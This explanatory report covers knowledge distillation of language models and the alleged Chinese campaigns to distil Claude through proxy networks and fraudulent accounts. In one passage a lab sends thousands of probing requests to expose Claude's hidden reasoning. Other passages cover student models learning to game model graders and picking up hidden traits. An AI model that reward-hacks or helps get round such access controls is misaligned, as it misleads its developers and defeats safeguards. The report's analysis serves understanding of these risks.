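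Here $\pi$ is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, $w_t$, given the question and the teacher's earlier tokens. The sum covers the teacher's reasoning as well as its answer. If the student assigns probabilities of 50, 10 and 80 per cent to three successive tokens, those tokens add 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22 to the loss. The second token accounts for most of the total, so training changes the student most where it would have written something else.

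A teacher can also help without supplying any text to copy. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, describes one version, in which the company collected 16 attempts at each question and compared each attempt's score with the group's average. If 4 of the 16 are right, the method gives each right attempt a value of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

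This kind of training needs problems and a reliable grader. Simple rules can grade mathematics, but DeepSeek found it hard to build a reliable grader for tasks such as writing. A stronger model can grade those tasks. It can also write new problems with tests, filter training data, and clean up reasoning traces. Anthropic alleges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that Chinese labs have used Claude in all of these ways.

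A student that learns from grades might eventually do better than its teacher, since judging an answer is often easier than producing one. But the student may learn to write whatever scores well, even if the answer is poor. *DeepSeek-R1* reports this problem with model graders, and DeepSeek used one only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of training.

### Why the working is worth more than the answer

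One training example DeepSeek published asks for the only whole number that makes a certain sum of square roots a whole number. The answer is 12. A student model trained on just the question and answer becomes more likely to write "12" after that question, but it may learn little else.

The reasoning trace for the same problem runs to several dozen lines. The model treats each square root as the long side of a right-angled triangle, uses calculus to find the smallest possible sum, and then rechecks its steps because the result looks too simple. It rules out a case in which the number would be zero, and puts 12 into the formula to check it. Most of these steps are useful in other problems. Each token of the trace is also a separate target for the student. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of working, so a trace can provide thousands of targets, compared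 with one or two from the answer.

According to DeepSeek, solutions written by people are a poor substitute for a model's reasoning traces because they often leave out the reflection and checking. A textbook normally prints the route that worked and omits the false starts, so a student model trained only on finished solutions sees few examples of what to do after a mistake. Traces also train the student to write at length before it answers, which gives it more chances to correct itself.

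*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tests whether the student learns anything deeper than the wording. The researchers fine-tuned a model with three billion weights on traces from a model with seven billion, then gave both models 128 traces and measured which sentences each one drew on most heavily while reading. The two models agreed more after the training than before it. This fits the idea that the student learns which steps of an argument matter, but the researchers call the test a first sanity check, and it covers only one pair of small models.

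### The 2023 experiment: style without ability

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT by training other models on its text seemed to work very well. In 2023 the makers of one copy, Vicuna, claimed that it had 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training their own copies. They fine-tuned freely available models with between 1.5 and 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that ChatGPT's users had posted online.

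About 70 paid raters compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, without knowing which was which. They judged about 70 per cent of the best copy's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The copies did much worse on tests with right and wrong answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-weight model's score fell from 20 to 15 after the training, while ChatGPT scored 31. Training on more conversations didn't raise scores on any benchmark the researchers tried.

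The copies had learned to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model did too 13 per cent of the time, and the most heavily trained copy 81 per cent. A second reply from ChatGPT was also a list 83 per cent of the time. The copies took on ChatGPT's authoritative tone as well. In one example, both models explained the difference between two training methods in the same tidy format, but the copy's explanation was wrong throughout, which raters who didn't know the subject could easily have missed.

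Copying one narrow skill worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of the test, then trained the same model on those instead. Its score rose from 20 to 27, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT on this one kind of task.

Gudibande and colleagues argued that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and that a little fine-tuning mainly changes how it presents that knowledge. They concluded that a developer would gain more from a better starting model than from more imitation. They also said they had tried only simple methods of collecting data, and that using the teacher as a grader might give better results.

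### The 2025 experiment: traces from R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released small models that it had trained on R1's outputs, and these had clearly gained ability as well as style. To test whether R1 had made the difference, DeepSeek took Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained separate copies in two ways.

DeepSeek fine-tuned one copy on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, making two or three passes through them and using no reinforcement learning. It trained the other copy only by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and science problems. The second copy made 512 attempts in each of more than 10,000 steps, or over five million attempts in total.

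| Test (per cent correct on the first attempt) | Reinforcement learning alone | Trained on R1's outputs | R1, the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics for school students) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled copy did better on every test and came fairly close to its teacher, R1. On AIME, its score was more than three-quarters of the way from the other copy's to R1's. This is good evidence that a small model can learn more from a strong teacher's traces than from a lot of its own practice. But DeepSeek had to train R1 first, so the result doesn't show that distillation is cheaper overall. A longer or better-designed run of reinforcement learning might also have narrowed the gap between the two copies.

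The smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9 on AIME. That was three times the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a far more general model that didn't write out long working. But the student scored well below GPT-4o on the science and programming tests. A very small model can apparently absorb a way of working through competition problems more easily than broad knowledge.

Frontier models have long overtaken ChatGPT as it was in 2023 and R1 as it was in 2025, but the two experiments are still worth comparing because their results were so different. DeepSeek's examples averaged about 5,400 tokens and totaled about 4.3 billion, nearly 30 times as much text as the largest set in the 2023 study. Most included reasoning, and DeepSeek could check the mathematical answers. Its starting models were also much better than those used in 2023. Any of these differences could explain part of the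 improvement, but the experiments don't show how much each contributed.

The number of examples a distiller needs depends on what it wants to copy. A few thousand were enough to improve short factual answers, while DeepSeek used hundreds of thousands of long ones to transfer reasoning across several subjects. Anthropic says its 2026 research found large gains in reasoning, programming and tool use from fewer exchanges than rival labs had collected. That could mean fewer than 400,000 or fewer than 151 million, the sizes of the smallest and largest campaigns it describes, by its count. Anthropic also has an interest in presenting distillation as effective.

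### Where the student stops short

Recent work mostly assumes that distillation can transfer ability and examines why some of it is lost. One limit is the quality of the teacher. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) compared two teachers of the same size, only one of them a reasoning model, for training models with under a billion weights to summarise articles on a user's own device. The reasoning teacher's summaries scored 88.6 on a checklist and its student's scored 75.1. The other teacher scored 68.8 and its student 56.9. Each student scored 12 to 14 points below its teacher, and the weaker teacher's student did no better than the same small model without distillation.

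But a stronger teacher isn't always better, because a student may be unable to follow a correct solution if the steps are too large for it. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) measures this by giving the student part of a correct solution and testing how often it can finish the rest. The paper cites 2025 research in which small models struggled with traces from stronger reasoners. A company with a weak model may therefore gain less from a frontier model's traces than a company that is already close behind.

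*Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) proposes another explanation, that a student can fall short in two ways that need different help. The researchers let teacher and student try each training problem eight times. If the teacher sometimes succeeds and the student never does, the student probably lacks an idea the solution needs. If the student succeeds but less often than the teacher, it has the idea and needs to become more reliable. The researchers present this as a hypothesis. Eight attempts can also mislead, because a student that solves a problem one time in ten will fail all eight about 43 per cent of the time.

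Student models still copy things they shouldn't. In the experiments behind *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), the teacher could see a worked solution while it guided the student. The student later had only the question, yet it wrote phrases such as "the given solution". The teacher was a version of the same model with extra information, not a rival's model, but the mistake resembles the confident nonsense of the 2023 copies.

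A student model may pick up things from its teacher that are not visible in the teacher's text. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) studies how a trait, such as a preference for dogs, can pass to a student that trains only on sequences of numbers written by the teacher. In one experiment, the transfer fell by roughly half when the researchers removed the random example numbers from the student's prompts, although those numbers carried no trait themselves. These models have only 160 million weights, and it is unclear how much of the effect would remain between large models from different companies.

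*Imprinting* (2026) tests a more practical version of the same worry. The researchers made one teacher more willing to go along with harmful requests and another less willing, then had each answer ordinary science and mathematics questions. From 16,364 questions, they kept only those that every teacher could answer correctly. The resulting training data contained no harmful requests or refusals, but the paper concludes that distillation can still shift a student's behaviour.

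The evidence is mixed on whether distilled models inherit safeguards. Anthropic says that Claude's don't carry over to models that other labs distil from it. But in 2023, Gudibande and colleagues found that their copies of ChatGPT became less toxic when trained on more of its conversations, because they had learned from it to decline certain requests. Both can be right, since a copy can learn refusals if its training data includes them, but a lab that wants only useful answers will probably filter them out. A copy also can't learn safeguards outside the model, such as the separate filters that Anthropic runs on requests about biological weapons.

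### Recovering actual weights

Distillation gives the student model new weights that make it behave similarly to the teacher. Researchers have also asked whether queries could reveal the teacher's own weights, which would bypass much of the security that labs have built to protect them.

So far, researchers have recovered only a small part of a production model's weights by querying it. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in queries. This layer turns the model's internal state into scores for words. The recovered numbers matched the originals only up to certain mathematical transformations. The paper also found the width of each model's internal state, 1,024 numbers for ada and 2,048 for babbage, which OpenAI had not confirmed. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo,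 it found the width and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost under $2,000.

Nobody can run a model from its last layer alone, and the attack didn't recover the earlier layers, which do nearly all the computation. The result matters mainly because many people had assumed that an ordinary customer could learn nothing exact about a model's internals. The width is also a useful clue to a model's size, which companies often keep secret.

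Progress since then has been modest. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes more precisely what an outsider can learn about the last layer and shows how to detect whether the model compresses its information one layer deeper. This reveals a feature of the model's design but not its weights, which a thief would still have to get from the lab's computers in the case of a frontier model.

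### Ordinary uses

Most distillation is uncontroversial, and Anthropic itself calls it a "widely used and legitimate training method". Frontier labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that they can sell more cheaply. The 2015 paper tested distillation on speech-recognition models built like the one behind Google's voice search on Android phones. Hinton and colleagues averaged the predictions of ten such models and distilled them into a single model the same size as one of the ten. It kept more than 80 per cent of the accuracy gained by averaging and needed a tenth of the computing power required to run all ten.

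A developer can also allow others to distil its models. DeepSeek made its small R1 models public so that people without a data centre could use them, and left other researchers to improve them with reinforcement learning. Models small enough to run on a phone can summarise a user's articles without sending them to a company's servers.

Some users of distillation want a student model simple enough for people to interpret. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) applies the method in a bank, with a complex model as the teacher. An interpretable student could help a bank employee explain to a customer why the model turned down a loan.

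## What copying campaigns have been alleged, and how good is the evidence?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all complained that Chinese companies distil their models without permission, and the American government has backed their complaints. The accusations have grown from some suspicious accounts in early 2025 to a claim in September 2026 that one company sent Claude more than 151 million requests in three months. There is good evidence that Chinese developers train models on the outputs of American ones. But claims about how large the campaigns were, and which model helped to train which, depend almost entirely on records that outsiders can't see.

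### From DeepSeek to Alibaba

In January 2025 DeepSeek's chatbot became the most popular free iPhone app. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that OpenAI said soon afterwards that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling OpenAI's models, and that DeepSeek was one of the companies it had investigated. In February 2026 OpenAI wrote to the House Select Committee on China, alleging that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Caixin's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said most such activity came from China, with occasional traces from Russia.

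*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Google made a similar complaint about Chinese companies that month. Then on 23 February Anthropic published the first detailed numbers. It said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax had together made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and its response.

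DeepSeek had the smallest share, at over 150,000 exchanges. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write out reasoning, grade answers for use in reinforcement learning, and produce versions of politically sensitive answers that would get past Chinese censorship. Moonshot and MiniMax mostly targeted Claude's programming and tool-use abilities.

In April, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, accused actors based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" in a memo to federal agencies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A State Department cable then accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reports. Anthropic had named the same three labs two months earlier, so the cable may not have added any independent evidence.

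In June Anthropic wrote to American lawmakers about Alibaba, whose AI lab makes the Qwen models. It alleged that Alibaba's operators had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to make 28.8 million exchanges. Anthropic's September report on misuse covered seven Chinese labs and gave counts for five.

| Accused lab | When Anthropic published | Period counted | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
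| DeepSeek | February | No dates | Over 150,000 | Unknown |
| Moonshot | February | No dates | Over 3.4 million | Unknown |
| MiniMax | February | No dates | Over 13 million | Unknown |
| Alibaba | June | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
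| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Comparing the totals is misleading because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's September total is about half of Moonshot's, but Anthropic counted it over two weeks instead of three months, so DeepSeek's daily average is more than three times as high.

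The government's most detailed accusation came on 8 September in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". They alleged that the six had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024. Those figures are vague, given that Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges to one of the six in three months.

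Five companies appear in both the advisory and Anthropic's September report. The advisory leaves out Xiaomi and SenseTime, which Anthropic accuses, and adds StepFun, which allegedly used Claude and GPT models to improve its Step 4 model between late 2025 and early 2026. This suggests that the agencies had information beyond Anthropic's published reports, although it could have come from the American labs.

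### How a banned customer gets in

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. A customer there who wants it can go through a proxy service, which is a reseller that passes on requests from people the developer would refuse. These services are also known as "transfer stations". Uren, drawing on research by Zilan Qian for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes a whole supply chain behind them. It works roughly like this:

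1. Suppliers open accounts in bulk, using foreign phone numbers and false identities. If forged documents don't satisfy the developer, agents may travel to a low-income country and recruit somebody to pass the identity check in person.
2. A proxy gathers the accounts into a pool and lets customers pay through Chinese payment systems.
3. When a customer sends a request, the proxy forwards it through one of the accounts, so the developer sees the account and the proxy's servers instead of the customer.
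4. The answer comes back the same way. If the developer bans an account, the proxy switches to another.

Anthropic says that some proxies also use stolen credit cards or access keys stolen from legitimate companies. It found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The larger operations spread their traffic over several routes, including cloud companies that resell the models, and remove identifying details from requests, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

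Access through a proxy can cost 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price. According to Uren, proxies manage this partly by collecting free credits for new accounts and by splitting one subscription among several customers. Some charge for a frontier model but secretly send the requests to a cheaper one. They also sell records of customers' prompts and the model's answers.

Students, professors, programmers and hobbyists buy from the same proxies as AI labs, so an account that is fraudulent by Anthropic's rules may have nothing to do with distillation. Anthropic said in February that proxies mix distillation traffic with unrelated requests to make the distillation harder to detect.

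A single account's traffic doesn't reveal much either. The accounts in the June letter averaged about 26 exchanges a day, assuming all of them were active for the full 45 days. A programmer with a coding tool could easily exceed that in an hour. Many of the accounts probably lasted only a few days before Anthropic banned them, so their rate while active would be higher. At the campaign's peak, Anthropic counted nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly one every 100 seconds from each account, day and night. One person wouldn't produce that traffic, but an automated pipeline would, and so would dozens of ordinary customers sharing the account through a proxy.

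### Second-hand transcripts

A proxy handles both the request and the answer, so it can save complete transcripts and sell them. Anthropic says many proxies do this without their users' knowledge. A lab that buys transcripts can train on Claude's answers without sending Claude any requests.

According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which got them from applications and routing services that people used to access Claude. Because the transcripts came from other people's accounts, the traffic alone is unlikely to have revealed SenseTime's involvement. But SenseTime allegedly also used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, which is presumably how Anthropic found out.

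The case against MiniMax relies more on inference. Anthropic says that MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company that doesn't disclose the connection. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, so Anthropic concludes that MiniMax created it to collect exchanges for training. The suspicion is reasonable, especially as Anthropic had already accused MiniMax of distillation in February. But reselling American models in China is profitable in itself, and the choice of models doesn't show what happened to the transcripts.

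Buyers of transcripts also risk getting answers from the wrong model. If a proxy has been passing off a cheaper model as Claude, a lab could buy its transcripts and train on them without noticing.

### Customers who unknowingly used Claude

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek answered some of their own customers with Claude. A customer who sent Kimi, Moonshot's model, a request would get Claude's reply, with nothing to show that another company's model had written it. Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Moonshot then allegedly saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training.

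Anthropic says DeepSeek was more selective. It looked for customers using DeepSeek's models through other companies' coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, and relayed some of their requests to Claude Opus.

A relay gives a lab's customers better answers than the lab's own model might have given, and it lets the lab collect realistic requests with a strong model's response to each. These requests tend to be more varied than made-up training questions.

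Anthropic received the customers' secrets along with their requests. It says that one user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of one person's movements around Chengdu, and that another set of requests exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. If this is accurate, people who had chosen a Chinese model were unknowingly sending sensitive material to an American company. That would give the Chinese authorities their own reasons to investigate the relays, whatever they think of distillation.

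Customers might be able to test this allegation. Those who saved the answers they received on the days in question could compare them with answers they get by running Kimi or DeepSeek's models on their own machines. The comparison would be messy, because a model trained on Claude's outputs may sound like Claude anyway. But a sudden improvement that disappeared after Anthropic banned the accounts would be hard to explain if the allegation were false.

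Xiaomi allegedly saved customers' conversations with its own MiMo models and later ran them through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suggests that Xiaomi may have offered a free trial of one MiMo model to collect such conversations, since most of the distillation began just as the trial was ending. But free trials are also ordinary marketing, so the timing is weak evidence of what Xiaomi had planned.

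### How an anonymous account leads to a lab

Because the accounts carry false names, Anthropic has to identify their users from other clues. In February it said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence, using the requests' internet addresses and technical details, the servers involved, and reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour.

The clues vary in strength. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests, which shows that somebody was running them together, but the accounts in any proxy's pool are also run together. MiniMax's traffic matched its public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours. A lab that wanted to train on the output of the best model available might switch that quickly, but so might a group of programmers who like to try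 the latest model.

Anthropic's strongest evidence points to individual people. It says it traced accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, and that details of other requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. These matches are hard to explain innocently if the details were genuine. But Anthropic hasn't published the details, and it didn't state what share of the exchanges it could link to named people. If, for example, it linked 50 accounts directly and the rest by similarity, most of the total would depend on how similar those other accounts really were.

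Linking an account to a lab's employee also doesn't prove distillation, because researchers at Chinese labs may just want help with their code. To show distillation, Anthropic relies on the content of the requests. It saw hundreds of coordinated accounts send near-identical prompts tens of thousands of times, all aimed at one narrow skill. One lab sent more than 12,000 test requests that an ordinary customer would have no reason to send, each trying a different way to expose reasoning that Claude normally hides. It then used the successful methods in a larger campaign.

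Shared proxies also make it hard to measure a campaign's size. Anthropic found that some of the accounts it associated with Alibaba were carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi too, so it can't attribute everything an account sends to one company. Suppose a pool of accounts sends 10 million exchanges, of which 6 million come from a lab and the rest from other customers. Counting by account would overstate the lab's campaign by two-thirds. Anthropic says Alibaba's software added the same fixed instruction to each request, so it could avoid this error for Alibaba by counting only the requests that contained it, but it hasn't said whether it did.

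### What 151 million exchanges would amount to

Even a correct count of a lab's exchanges with Claude would not equal its number of training examples, because labs throw away bad answers and also use Claude for other work. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help develop training environments and its internal infrastructure. Zhipu allegedly made over 3 million exchanges in ten days in June, but used most of them to clean up material it had already distilled. About 770,000 of the exchanges went through the part of its software that cleaned reasoning traces.

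Relayed requests also complicate the count. Moonshot's relay carried about 30,000 requests a day during the period Anthropic describes, compared with an average of 250,000 a day for everything attributed to Moonshot. If that period was typical and Anthropic included the relay in its total, about an eighth of the exchanges attributed to Moonshot began as questions from Moonshot's customers. Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these for training, which could mean nearly all of them or very few.

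Programming tasks make the numbers look even larger, because a model working as an agent may write some code, run it, read the error message and try again, and each step can be a separate exchange. At an assumed 50 exchanges per task, 151 million exchanges would amount to about 3 million tasks, which would still be a huge collection.

The published figures also omit undetected campaigns, and they don't count purchased transcripts towards the buyer's total. They could therefore overstate the amount of training data and still understate how much of Claude's output Chinese labs have obtained.

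### Alibaba's two totals

Anthropic's two counts for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The June letter covered 22 April to 5 June, and the September report covered May, June and July. If the exchanges in the June letter were spread evenly over its 45 days, about 23 million of the 28.8 million fell in May or early June and should also be in the later count. The combined total would then be about 157 million exchanges, rather than the 180 million that simple addition gives.

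This leaves about 128 million exchanges for the 56 days after 5 June, or 2.3 million a day. That is more than three times the campaign's earlier rate and about three-quarters of its peak of nearly 3 million a day. The campaign could have sustained this for eight weeks. Anthropic says that when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

But Anthropic may also have rechecked its records and found traffic from May that it had missed, or it may have broadened its definition of what counts. If the campaign really tripled, Alibaba expanded it in the same weeks that Anthropic's accusation became public. If Anthropic had missed most of the traffic the first time, its detection in June was much worse than the letter implied. The account numbers don't show which explanation is right, because the June letter mentions more than 25,000 accounts, while the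 September report gives the size of only one of Alibaba's two main pools. Anthropic could clear this up by publishing weekly totals and stating which exchanges it counts as part of a campaign.

### Teachers that came out after their student

The advisory's case against DeepSeek conflicts with the models' release dates. The agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released the first version of V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Of the 12, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a model the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini" existed by then. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, after even the period the agencies give.

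The best explanation is probably that the agencies mixed up several versions of DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek kept updating V3 until the end of 2025, and the later versions could have been trained on output from GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5. It also updated R1 in May 2025, when Claude 3.7 was already available. If so, much of the list could be right about DeepSeek's models in general, but the stated period would be wrong. Sonnet 4.5 still couldn't have helped to train any version of R1.

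The mistake matters because the agencies use the list to argue that DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. That figure comes from the report on the first version of V3, and nearly all of the listed models came out after that report. DeepSeek may well have distilled GPT-4 or GPT-4o for the first V3, but most of the list is irrelevant to the agencies' claim about its cost.

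Moonshot's entry is odd too. It lists GPT-oss-20b as a target of malicious distillation, although OpenAI has publicly released the model's weights and Moonshot could have run it on its own computers without a proxy or a false account. The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot's campaign in some detail but names only Opus. It says that just one of its distillation cases involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is by Zhipu, which gave up. It is surprising that Anthropic's report omits the claim, because Anthropic runs Fable and sees its traffic, though the agencies might know something about Moonshot that Anthropic didn't publish.

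These errors suggest that nobody checked the lists very carefully, though not that the agencies invented the campaigns. The lists are therefore weak evidence that a particular American model helped to train a particular Chinese one.

### What outsiders can check

No outside auditor appears to have published a review of the labs' logs. The American companies have mostly taken their complaints to Congress and the press. If they sued, the accused companies could demand to see the records and question the people who interpreted them. According to Caixin, a Chinese intellectual-property specialist thinks the companies prefer lobbying because neither country's law clearly defines distillation, so their reluctance to sue doesn't necessarily mean their evidence is weak.

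Some experts still find the case convincing. Toner (2026), a researcher on American and Chinese AI who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that there was "strong evidence" of Chinese companies using distillation to extract capabilities from American models. She testified in April, before Anthropic had published anything about Alibaba. Her claim is also that distillation happens, which is easier to support than any of the counts.

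The best public evidence comes from Chinese developers themselves. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described taking about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They then scored and refined the material and used it to train smaller Qwen models. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* draws on dozens of other papers from 2024 to 2026.

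These documents don't depend on the American labs' logs, and their authors had no reason to incriminate themselves. They show that people at Alibaba were training on outputs from OpenAI's models more than a year before Anthropic accused the company. But this research was published openly, and some of it used only thousands of examples. The documents can't confirm that Alibaba ran a covert campaign against Claude with thousands of false accounts.

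Elon Musk, the head of the American company xAI, acknowledged under cross-examination that it had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models, according to Engadget. This is one of the clearest admissions by a developer, and it means the evidence in this case doesn't depend on interpreting logs.

The general allegation is more credible because several companies make it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep separate logs, and both accuse DeepSeek. Anthropic also made specific claims about Alibaba, which is listed in New York and could badly embarrass Anthropic if the claims were false. But the American labs compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also campaigns for limits on chip exports to China, and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them. Caixin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic strongly backed the investigation behind the advisory, so the government's conclusions aren't fully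 independent of theirs.

An independent expert could audit the 151 million exchanges without exposing anyone's secrets. The expert could draw 1,000 at random and check how many carried the marks of Alibaba's software and how many looked like training data. This sample would estimate each share to within about three percentage points.

### What the accused have answered

DeepSeek's researchers told referees during the 2025 peer review of their R1 paper that they had not trained R1 on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that they had trained its base model on web text, some of which AI had generated. Their denial covers only OpenAI's models and the first version of R1, so it doesn't address what Anthropic says DeepSeek did with Claude in 2026.

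The companies did not immediately respond to the press about most of the later accusations. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported the February claims. Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reported that none of the six companies in the September advisory responded immediately. Companies often stay silent because their lawyers advise it, so this is poor evidence of guilt. But it means nobody has publicly offered another explanation for the accounts.

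The Global Times article quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, who says that distillation is a common technique and that Anthropic wants to hold back China's progress. Neither point contradicts the claim that Alibaba used 25,000 false accounts. About three months later, Anthropic also accused SenseTime.

In April, China's embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "pure slander", according to Lawfare. In September its spokesman, Liu Chang, told Bloomberg that the advisory was a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry". In both statements, the embassy rejected the accusations in general without disputing any particular campaign.

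Chinese officials were more conciliatory in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters. They made no concrete commitments.

The evidence that the Chinese government was involved is thin. The American agencies say it was "likely" aware of the campaigns. If they used the word as American intelligence analysts normally do, it means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. Even if the government was aware of the campaigns, it may not have ordered them. The Chinese policy documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through industry, but contain no instruction to distil American models. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Chinese developers had recently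 asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its outputs.

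## How much do rivals gain from distillation?

American agencies and some independent model builders give nearly opposite answers about how much rivals gain from distillation, and nobody has published a measurement that would settle the question. The number of exchanges a lab has had with Claude doesn't show how much its own model improved.

NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the six accused companies' work on models. They add that it significantly shortens development and lowers the cost of training a frontier model. Uren reports that Anthropic claimed in a June letter to lawmakers that Alibaba's campaign would help Chinese companies sooner match the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic has released only to selected customers.

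Most of the people who think the gain is smaller train models themselves. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation helps Chinese labs, but he doesn't think it is crucial to what they have achieved. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that losing access to American models wouldn't massively hamper Chinese labs. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects a temporary setback for some of them, worse for independent labs than for big technology companies.

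Both sides have a stake in the answer. American labs backed the investigation behind the agencies' advisory, while Zyphra distils other companies' models and Lambert's team trained Olmo 3 partly on synthetic data. The two sides are also partly answering different questions. The agencies emphasise how much the accused companies use distillation, and the critics ask what would happen if it stopped. A company could use distilled text in every model it makes and still be delayed by only a month or two if it had to do without it.

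### Where distilled text enters training

Chinese labs pretrain their models on far more text than they could get from Claude. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, Alibaba about 36 trillion for Qwen3, Moonshot 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2 and Zhipu 23 trillion for GLM-4.5. All four also describe using reinforcement learning in the later stages of training. Labs mostly use distilled text between pretraining and reinforcement learning, as worked examples that give the model a start on a new kind of problem.

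In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, and another model's answers are a poor substitute. Lambert says producing those attempts takes most of the computing power in this stage of training. He expects distilled examples to account for less of the final performance as labs do more reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek has shown that a lab can do without the worked examples. It trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, straight after pretraining. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* acknowledges that this was less efficient and the results were slightly odd, but it worked. The experiment doesn't show what a lab could do without any help from other models, because DeepSeek's pretraining data included AI-written web text.

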